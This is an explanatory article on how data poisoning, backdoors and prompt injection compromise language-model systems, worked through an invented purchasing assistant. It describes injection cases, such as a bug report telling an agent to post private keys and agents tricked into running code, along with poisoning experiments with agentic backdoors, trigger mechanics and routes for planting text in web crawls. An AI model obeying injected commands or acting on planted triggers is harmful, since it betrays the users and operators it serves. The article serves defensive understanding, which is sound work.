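# How crafted triggers and poisoned inputs put malicious commands and toxic data into AI systems, and how to protect against them

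## What the warning means and where hostile material can enter

An attacker can often make an AI system misbehave without breaking into the computer that runs it, by supplying some of the text, images or records that the system learns from or reads. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Three kinds matter most to anyone who builds on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Data poisoning is planting or altering data that a model learns from, or that a system looks up, to change the outputs in the way the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input, such as a word, phrase or style. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user.

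Warnings about "engineering triggers" that feed malicious commands or toxic data to AI conflate these families. "Engineering triggers" is not an established technical term. The main catalogues of attacks don't list it, and its origin is unclear. "Toxic data" is only slightly clearer. It can mean any false, biased or harmful material that an AI system takes in, even if that material contains no command or trigger.

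Loose wording matters because no single defence covers every attack. A filter that searches incoming email for commands cannot find a backdoor that came with the model, and an audit of training records does not check the emails the system receives later.

### What a language model learns from and what it reads

A language model takes a stretch of text, computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The result depends on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers set during training, which usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the predictions closer to the text that follows. In fine-tuning, the same developer or somebody else continues training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose,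 such as good answers to customers' questions or one company's records. The resulting behaviour is spread across the parameters rather than written down as rules, and reading the parameters does not reveal it.

Some developers keep their model's parameters private and sell access to the model. Others publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain.

After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so any information about the current task has to arrive in its input. Ordinary software assembles that input from the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the user's message, usually with the earlier conversation. Many applications also search a document store or the web and add the results before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the model can call other programs, their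 output is added too. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's summary of a security list, points out that all these pieces reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore act on the model like an instruction from its operator.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending mail, running code or making payments. The model writes a request in a set format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. This loop repeats until the task is finished. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a simple case in which a programmer asks an assistant for the newest bug report on a project. An outsider wrote the report and included an instruction to post the programmer's private keys on a public site. The instruction enters the input with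 the rest of the report, and the assistant may well follow it.

PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of a public attack catalogue, records a May 2025 exercise in which the security blog Embrace the Red built a website to attract agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The site used a trick that fraudsters play on people, persuading them to copy and run a malicious command. The trick also worked on the agents, and the researcher could get them to run arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

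### Two questions that separate the attacks

It helps to ask whether hostile material enters during training or during use, and whether it carries a command or only false information. Here are the answers for a company that uses AI in purchasing.

| | Carries a command | Carries only a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Enters during training** | Backdoor: doctored purchase records teach the model to approve any invoice that contains a certain odd phrase | Data poisoning: doctored purchase records show a chronically late supplier as punctual, and the model learns to recommend it |
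| **Enters during use** | Prompt injection: a supplier's email contains a line telling the model to forward a rival's price list | Data poisoning: a web page gives a false market price, and the model repeats it |

The backdoor cell uses the word "command" somewhat loosely. Here the command is a rule that the model learns from examples in doctored records, such as to approve when a certain phrase appears. The records need not contain an explicit order. The attacker must then get the phrase into the finished model's input, so a backdoor needs two deliveries, possibly years apart, and a defender can interrupt either.

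Falsehoods get less attention than commands, though they are older and in one respect harder to catch. NIST, the US standards agency, gave two examples of toxic data in a January 2024 article. In the first, someone adds many instances of inappropriate language to the conversation records used to train a chatbot, which then treats that language as ordinary when it talks to customers. In the second, someone inserts incorrect information into a web page or online document that an AI system then absorbs. NIST called this second kind an "abuse attack" at the time, but the term has since dropped out of its index. False information is harder to spot than a command embedded in an invoice because it doesn't look out of place. A false price looks exactly like a true one, so only comparison with an independent source will expose it.

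The table separates training from use, but data can pass from use back into training. *AI システムを守る* ("Securing AI Systems"; Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, depicts a typical system as two environments, one for training and one for operation, with data from operation flowing back for further fine-tuning. In a company that retrains every quarter, an email that had no effect as a prompt injection in March can return as a training example in April. The same email then belongs in the table's other row and needs a different defence.

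### The example assistant and its inputs

Suppose a manufacturing company runs a purchasing assistant. The company downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on several years of its own purchase records. Staff ask the assistant questions such as where to buy forty replacement pumps. To answer, it reads suppliers' emails and web pages and searches a company document store that holds contracts, price lists and purchasing policy. It can also send email and draft payments, and someone in the accounts department releases the payments. This invented system, called the example assistant from here on, is fairly ordinary in design and has every weakness described so far.

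Mapping where hostile material can enter means tracing everything that can influence an output, starting with the model's parameters and working outwards. For each input, it helps to ask who could write to it, because often more people can than are supposed to.

| Input | Who can write to it | What a successful attack could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Its developer; anyone who retrained, converted or re-uploaded it before the company fetched it | A backdoor that approves invoices bearing a trigger; malicious code that runs when the file loads |
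| Purchase records for fine-tuning | Staff; contractors who prepared the data; suppliers, whose invoices and emails the records copy | A lasting preference for one supplier; a backdoor |
| System prompt | The company's own developers | Changed rules in every conversation |
| Staff member's request | Employees; a thief with an employee's password; the author of any text an employee pastes in | Disclosure of contracts; payment drafts that break policy |
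| Supplier emails | Anyone who has the address | Confidential prices mailed to an outsider; a payment draft to the attacker's account |
| Web pages | The site's owner; anyone who can post a review or comment there; anyone who has broken into the site | False prices or credentials in a recommendation; the same commands as in an email |
| Document store | Staff; any system that files attachments automatically, and so the people who sent them | False terms or commands that reach every employee who later searches the subject |
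| Tool descriptions and results | The makers and operators of each connected service; whoever supplies the data it returns | A false "account verified" message; commands inside an apparently routine reply |

Every row except the system prompt lists someone outside the company. Those inputs are therefore at least partly untrusted content, meaning input that someone outside the operator's control could have written or changed. Companies tend to think of purchase records as internal, and legally they are, but suppliers wrote the item descriptions, the invoice notes and half the correspondence in them. A supplier could word this year's invoices to influence next year's model.

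The first row deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because running a model on one's own machines feels safe. ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, a working draft, grants that local models are somewhat safer than hosted ones because no data leaves the premises, but adds that they may still behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list "code injection" as a separate attack, in which the attacker distributes a model file containing malicious code that compromises the system of whoever uses it. This attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and the risk is the same as in running any untrusted program. The model's documentation doesn't protect against it because, as Respan notes, documentation describes where a model came from without guaranteeing it.

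Emails and web pages are the easiest way in because the attacker needs no access to the system and very little knowledge of it. A command that arrives this way, in content the system reads rather than from the user, is an indirect prompt injection.

The document store is a subtler case because staff trust it, and most designs for the assistant would too. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT firm, quotes a warning from the security foundation OWASP that text planted in a "low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket or feedback form, makes a user's model act with the user's far greater permissions. In our example, the assistant can open the contracts folder, which the sender of the attachment could never have done. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that an injection written into a document store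 or a model's long-term memory taints every later session that reads from it. The example assistant has no long-term memory yet, but if the company adds one, the map will need a ninth row.

An attacker can also combine rows. For example, a supplier's email might announce new bank details, and the assistant might check them against the document store, where an attachment from the same sender contains the same details. The two sources match because one attacker is behind both. Checking more sources helps only if different people control them.

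The mail tool can probably do more damage than the payment tool. A person checks each payment draft and may notice a wrong account number, though a busy reviewer may miss it. An email that gives a competitor the company's negotiated prices can't be taken back once the assistant sends it. Outgoing mail can also pass any hostile material the assistant has picked up to a supplier's own assistant.

### How the main catalogues classify these attacks

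Anyone documenting this map for an auditor or a customer will come across four public catalogues. They describe much the same attacks but classify them by different criteria, so the names differ.

NIST's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough of these taxonomies, and its use is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by the property they violate: availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether it works correctly) or privacy. For generative AI, it adds two groups, misuse and supply chain. An attack that can serve several goals appears under several headings, and prompt injection appears under four of the five.

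Kiribuchi and colleagues object to this, pointing out that NIST gives the single idea of model poisoning three different numbers, and that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" are technically the same attack seen from two sides. Their own guide sorts attacks only by mechanism into eleven types, including data poisoning, model poisoning, prompt injection and code injection, and lists eleven consequences separately. This makes it easier to fill in a map like the one above, because the attack and its consequence go into different columns.

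MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, follows the habits of ordinary cybersecurity. It lists tactics, meaning what an attacker is after, and techniques, meaning how they get it, and ties them to documented cases. OWASP (2026), in the list it published on 3 August, ranks risks for people who build applications. The ten, in the order SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives, are:

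1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind retrieval)
10. Improper output handling

Five attacks on the example assistant would be classified in the four catalogues as follows. The ATLAS names come from version 4.8, which Kiribuchi and colleagues matched to their own attack types.

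| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False purchase records, no trigger | Data poisoning or targeted poisoning | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Records that plant a backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | Backdoor ML model | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Tampered model download | Model poisoning, under supply chain | Publish poisoned models | Supply chain, or data and model poisoning | Model poisoning |
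| Command in a supplier's email | Indirect prompt injection | LLM prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| False document in the store | No separate index entry | RAG poisoning | Data and model poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection |

The disagreement in the last row matters most. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify ATLAS's "RAG poisoning" as prompt injection, which is reasonable if the planted document contains a command. If it contains only a false price, the label is misleading, because a team could install a command filter, consider prompt injection dealt with, and leave the false price in place. OWASP's 2026 edition handles this better. According to Respan, it extends poisoning to any point where a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and recognises that many attacks on retrieval succeed without any instructions in the content.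 But OWASP is inconsistent, because *Development-time threats*, in its separate AI Exchange catalogue, treats data poisoning as something that happens while developers are building the system.

Backdoors are also classified inconsistently. NIST lists them separately, while the Japanese guide includes them under data poisoning and maps ATLAS's backdoor technique to three of the guide's own types: data poisoning, model poisoning and, where the attacker hides a program in the model, code injection. Whether the attacker poisoned the data or the model itself matters to anyone tracing an incident. The distinction is less useful to someone who has a finished model and no record of its history, since the backdoor may behave identically in both cases.

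"Trigger" has two meanings. In the literature on backdoors, it is a feature of the input that sets off behaviour planted in training. MITRE's *Triggered*, an ATLAS entry under prompt injection, uses the word for a user's action or an event in the victim's environment that sets off a malicious prompt, which may have been there for some time. In the example assistant, the prompt could sit in an unread email until an employee asks for a summary of the week's supplier correspondence. The model has not been tampered with, so inspecting its parameters would reveal nothing. PromptRiskDB lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated". Both meanings fit the phrase "engineering triggers", so anyone who receives a warning in those words should ask the sender which one they mean.

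Sources also disagree about the term "jailbreak". ATLAS lists it separately from prompt injection, while OWASP treats it as a kind of direct prompt injection in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its safety rules. Kiribuchi and colleagues avoid using it as the name of an attack because it describes the attacker's goal, not the method. The disagreement hardly matters for a purchasing assistant, because its users are employees and most of the danger comes from text that other people wrote.

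Supply chain attacks do not fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy. The index for generative AI lists only model poisoning as a supply chain attack, but the body of the taxonomy also includes data poisoning. Cisco, whose staff helped to write the taxonomy, explains that supply chain attacks are left out of the main diagram because they do not violate any property specific to a model. Since June 2025, the publication page for the taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, which matters to anyone copying NIST's identifiers into a compliance document.

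References to OWASP's risk numbers should include the year, because "LLM05" meant improper output handling in the 2025 edition and means data and model poisoning in the 2026 one. Without the year, an old audit finding can now point to the wrong risk. The list's scope has also narrowed. According to Invicti, it now covers the model as a component inside an application, and a companion list from December 2025 covers the model as an actor with tools and memory. Both lists apply to the example assistant because it drafts payments and sends mail.

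The 2026 ranking is the first that OWASP has checked against a record of incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave this record a quarter of the weight, with the rest going to a vote among practitioners. The vote put prompt injection first, but the incident count alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this gap to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. The count would also be low if successful injections mostly went unnoticed, or if companies noticed them and kept quiet, so it is not enough to support Invicti's stronger conclusion that the defences work.

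Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the record. That is at least a reason to take the falsehood column seriously. However, OWASP's category includes a model's own mistakes as well as planted falsehoods, so the count does not measure how often an attacker was responsible.

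## Guarding the training data

Two inputs on the example assistant's map take effect through training: the downloaded model, which its developer trained largely on web text, and the purchase records that the company used for fine-tuning. Outsiders wrote much of the web text and the records, and the risk this poses depends on how much text an attacker has to plant. If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, a bigger dataset helps protect the model by diluting the poison, but if it needs a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to put them.

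A few hundred documents can change a model because training makes many small corrections to its parameters. If a strange string of characters appears in a few hundred documents and random gibberish follows it every time, those documents all push the parameters in the same direction. The billions of pages without the string barely counteract this, since they contain no example of what should follow it. A false claim about a familiar subject has less effect because accurate pages produce opposing corrections. For example, a few hundred pages that give the wrong boiling point of water compete with millions that give the right one. This explanation is simplified, but it fits most of the experiments below.

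### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest test of how much poisoned data an attack needs. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experimenters had usually given the attacker a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, enough to fill a large number of web pages.

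The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so bigger models saw proportionally more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, it also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. It ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

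The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured in a freshly pretrained model, while most other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so it is low for sensible prose and very high for random tokens. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate visibly damaged text.

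The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, more than twenty times the share, but the attack worked no better there.

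Two experiments count against the explanation that bigger models' ability to learn from fewer examples happens to cancel the dilution from their larger datasets. The half and double runs changed the amount of clean text fourfold while holding the model's size fixed, and the backdoor still took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents. In the second experiment, the team taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate corrections.

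The third experiment matters most to the purchasing company because it concerns fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

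Souly and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. They planted simple behaviours in pretraining and did not check whether those would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. The figure of 250 is not a fixed threshold either, because they tested nothing between 100 and 250 and the result applies only to this payload. Readers can easily miss this last point, because UK AISI's short announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, mentions theft of sensitive data as something backdoors can do but omits that the models in the experiment produced gibberish.

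### Harder payloads and later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more harmful attack, which was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script on the user's machine. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, first with worked examples, then with preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers), and finally with practice on tasks with checkable results.

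They compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were mock conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and others were ordinary-looking technical prose, such as a change log or a manual page, that stated the rule as a fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads. The other was an ordinary folder path containing a company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker.

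With the ordinary trigger in prose, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With mock conversations the figure was 3.2%, and with the rare string in prose it was 10.5%. The rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. On a standard set of clean prompts the agents never issued the command, and their general ability matched that of unpoisoned models.

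In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 documents at 0.0005% of the corpus, so the result at 0.1% must have taken about half a million documents, some 2,000 times as many as in the earlier experiment. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. This was a single run with the rare string. In tokens, that is slightly more poison than Souly and colleagues used to break a 13-billion-parameter model completely, so harder behaviour evidently needs more poison. Nobody tested the ordinary trigger at these low doses, though it is the more worrying kind. And since all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed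 share of the corpus.

It also can't show what happens in much larger models. The best evidence on those comes from fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoning.

Studies disagree on whether later clean training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that after 2% of the examples used to teach a model to refuse were poisoned, the trigger produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time, but that clean preference training afterwards deactivated a backdoor of this kind. Hu and colleagues found that preference training made almost no difference to their backdoor, which ran a script when a certain folder name appeared. The likeliest reason is that preference training usually deals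 with harmful answers, so it corrects a backdoor that produces them but not one that runs a script. If so, later training removes planted behaviour only when it happens to cover that behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't count on that.

In some attacks, the share of poisoned data does matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had one model write short answers to everyday questions while instructed to love some target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest, which looked like a dataset about being concise. The fine-tuned models still favored the target. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so doubling the number at the same percentage did not make the attack more effective.

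General damage to a model's quality also grows with the share of training data that is poisoned, and a tiny share does little general harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ = P(poisoned)/P(clean) − 1. They found Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Smooth textbook models predict a = 2, because the parameters shift in proportion to ε and the damage near an optimum grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponent was not a whole number. They propose that this is because rare examples carry much of the useful signal, so a model can't discard outliers without losing some of it.

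How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the goal. A simple backdoor with a rare trigger takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but biasing a model broadly or degrading its overall performance requires poisoning a certain proportion of the training data.

### How planted text gets collected

These experimenters all put the poison directly into the training set, but a real attacker has to get it there first, and many researchers think this is the hard part. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that secure collection, rigorous cleaning and several stages of training make poisoning difficult in practice. Anthropic partly agrees, and points out that attackers were always limited less by the number of documents than by getting any given document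 included. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the classic demonstration that training data can be poisoned, described two methods. Many datasets at the time, especially those of captioned images, were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the contents separately. Some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and put new content there, which everyone who later downloaded the dataset would receive. About $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of such a dataset. The second method targeted Wikipedia, whose official snapshot copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit each article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the bad version even if a volunteer undid the edit minutes later.

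Large open text datasets now draw almost entirely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and distribute the text itself, so an attacker can no longer poison them by buying a domain after the crawl. Wikipedia is a tiny part of these datasets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in one current corpus, Dolma 3. They looked for a way to poison the data that still works and settled on comment sections.

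Researchers estimated how much planted comment text would survive to training. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments. When they substituted their own text for real comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Rules about length and repetition, a language check and a quality score then removed all but 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset, which is well within reach of automated commenting.

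This estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also didn't post on live sites, so they couldn't measure how many comments a spam filter would have stopped. On the other hand, an attacker can skip pages without comment sections, which avoids the first and largest loss. Advertisements are useless for this attack because their content never appears in the extracted text.

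Web crawls are certainly collecting some material that looks planted. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tracked English-language articles from the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian propaganda sites, in the web archive Common Crawl, and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It may, but the articles were counted before any filtering for training, so the count doesn't show how many end up in a training set.

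He and colleagues' objection therefore holds up better for a small dataset that trusted staff wrote from scratch, which an outsider has little chance of poisoning, than for the open web, where filters make poisoning harder but don't prevent it. The purchase records are closer to the open web than to the staff-written dataset, despite appearances. The company files each supplier's invoice itself, so a supplier doesn't have to get past any curation.

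### False text without a trigger

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, is the best-known study of plain falsehoods in training data. Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to the paper's results as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The attack took 2,000 articles, which the researchers generated for $5. The damaged models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, but checking the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

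The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The number of articles and the amount of training data are both twenty times those in the original attack, so the researchers assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. This still seems the right assumption for a falsehood with no trigger, but the attack is so cheap that a larger training set offers little protection.

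Rarer subjects should be even easier to poison, since there is less true text to outweigh. Supplementary figures to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* show that depression and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical terms in the Pile, a well-known open dataset, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A single supplier of industrial pumps is a far rarer subject than any of these, so most of what the example assistant learns about it may come from the supplier itself.

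The medical study is probably also the source of a statistic that China's Ministry of State Security used on 5 August 2025, when it warned that training data containing 0.01% false text can increase harmful output by 11.2%. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reported the warning in China Daily and attributed the figure only to "research". Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, also gave an increase of 7.2% for 0.001% false text.

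Those two numbers closely match the vaccine experiment. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, over 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information at 0.01%, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%. If these are the same results, 11.2% is the share of answers that were harmful, and someone misreported it as an increase. If five answers in a hundred were harmful to begin with, an 11.2% increase would bring that to fewer than six, while a share of 11.2% means about eleven. The researchers reported an increase of 4.8% for 0.001%, which doesn't match the newspaper's 7.2% either, though it may come from a different model. Either way, the 11.2% figure describes the effect of purpose-written vaccine misinformation on medical models. It doesn't show what 0.01% of assorted false text would do to a general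 chatbot, and it is unsuitable for a risk assessment of a purchasing system.

In January 2026, a group of industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to insert links that feed poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers. In a Register report reproduced by Briefly as *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, an anonymous employee of a major US technology company said that the 250-document paper had inspired the campaign. Red Hot Cyber reports that the participants have given up on regulation and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI.

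The people behind Poison Fountain seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from the paper. The 250 documents made models produce gibberish when their input contained one particular string, but the models otherwise worked normally. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues found that this requires poisoning a substantial share of the training data. Crawler operators can avoid collecting the poisoned data once they know where the links lead. The campaign shows that some of the people with a motive to poison training data work inside the industry and understand how companies collect it.

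### Protecting the purchase records

The company can take six measures against all this, and the order matters because the later ones depend on the earlier.

Guarding the training data should begin with source records, which show where each item came from, who wrote it, when it arrived and who has changed it since. For purchase records, the company needs these details for each field, so that it can tell a supplier's invoice note from a delivery date entered by a warehouse clerk. Companies often lose this distinction when somebody exports everything into one training file. Graf and colleagues recommend that developers separate readers' comments from the page around them, then remove them or check them separately. For purchase records, the equivalent is to remove suppliers' free text unless the model needs it. Source records also let the company find and remove everything that one supplier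 contributed. They won't reveal that a genuine supplier has worded its invoices to influence the model, because they will correctly list that supplier as the author.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A digital signature shows who vouched for the hash. If the company hashes and signs each month's records on the day it closes the books, a later check will reveal whether a contractor has since altered a few hundred rows. The same check defeats the expired-domain attack if the dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of the original content. Neither hashes nor signatures help with poison that was already in the data when the hash was computed.

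Deduplication, the removal of identical and nearly identical items, stops attacks that rely on simple repetition but does little against more careful attackers. Graf and colleagues found that it made no difference to the survival of their comments, and Hu and colleagues varied their documents across 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles so that no two would be alike. In purchasing, deduplication could also remove honest monthly invoices, which are nearly identical. A cap on the number of records from each supplier would probably help more. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, given what Souly and colleagues found about fine-tuning. They cite an earlier attack on a smaller model in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give a chosen phrase negative associations. A supplier that sends an invoice every week would send more than 100 in two years.

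Most people start with filtering, which catches crude attacks such as gibberish, odd strings, and mock conversations. It may catch less than it appears to. In the comment experiment, the filters removed about 94% of the planted pages, but they also removed about 93% of pages with natural comments, so they were rejecting comment pages in general rather than detecting poison. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite every document removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

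Draganov and colleagues took this furthest, testing eleven defences that work on the data. None reliably stopped the attack, even a filtering model given an exact description of how it worked and what it promoted. In their main experiments, however, every example in the dataset came from the attacker's model. A bought-in set of synthetic training examples is produced this way, unlike purchase records, so the company should refuse such a set unless it knows which model wrote it and under what instructions.

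Comparing purchase records with data the supplier doesn't control is the useful way to filter out ordinary falsehoods. If an invoice lists the goods as arriving on the 3rd but the warehouse scanned them on the 19th, a person should review the record, and it should stay out of the training file.

The fifth measure is a held-out comparison. The company keeps a set of records that staff have checked by hand out of training and uses them to test the finished model. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that it can also fine-tune a second copy without one supplier's records and ask both models the same purchasing questions. If only the model trained on that supplier's records recommends the supplier, the difference is worth investigating. This comparison is a good way to find a general bias, but it is nearly worthless against a backdoor because the test questions won't contain the trigger. At the largest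 size, the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Looking for triggers in a finished model requires other methods.

If the company finds signs of poisoning, it has to retrain. The safer way is to discard the fine-tuned model, return to the model as originally downloaded, and fine-tune again without the suspect records. Continuing to train the affected model on clean records is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that this weakens a backdoor slowly and at a rate they could not predict, and the agents that Hu and colleagues trained kept their backdoors through three stages of clean training. Starting over requires an untouched copy of the original model, a hash to verify it, and source records good enough to show which rows to leave out. It doesn't remove whatever the original developer's training data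 put into the downloaded model, because the company never saw that data and can't redo that training.

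## Checking a model for hidden triggers

To find a backdoor that came with its downloaded model, the company has to examine the model itself.

### The definition and a toy example

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, set out the usual definition. Clean training data consists of pairs (x, y), each an input and the answer the developer wants. An attacker chooses a trigger t and a function g that applies it to an input, for example by inserting a word or rewriting the text in a particular style. The attacker then adds poisoned pairs (g(x, t), y*), where y* is the answer the attacker wants. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

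L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x, θ)

where the sum runs over clean and poisoned pairs alike. The loss L falls as the model assigns more probability to the answers in the data. The formula treats both kinds of pair the same, so a model reaches the lowest loss by giving the normal answer without the trigger and the attacker's answer with it.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's answer, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy.

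*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In the poisoned training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers "Lima", but it answers "Quito" if the question starts with the phrase. Accuracy on questions without the phrase is about 88% with or without the backdoor, so a tester could ask ten thousand of them and see no sign of it. The tester also has almost no chance of guessing the phrase, because it is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

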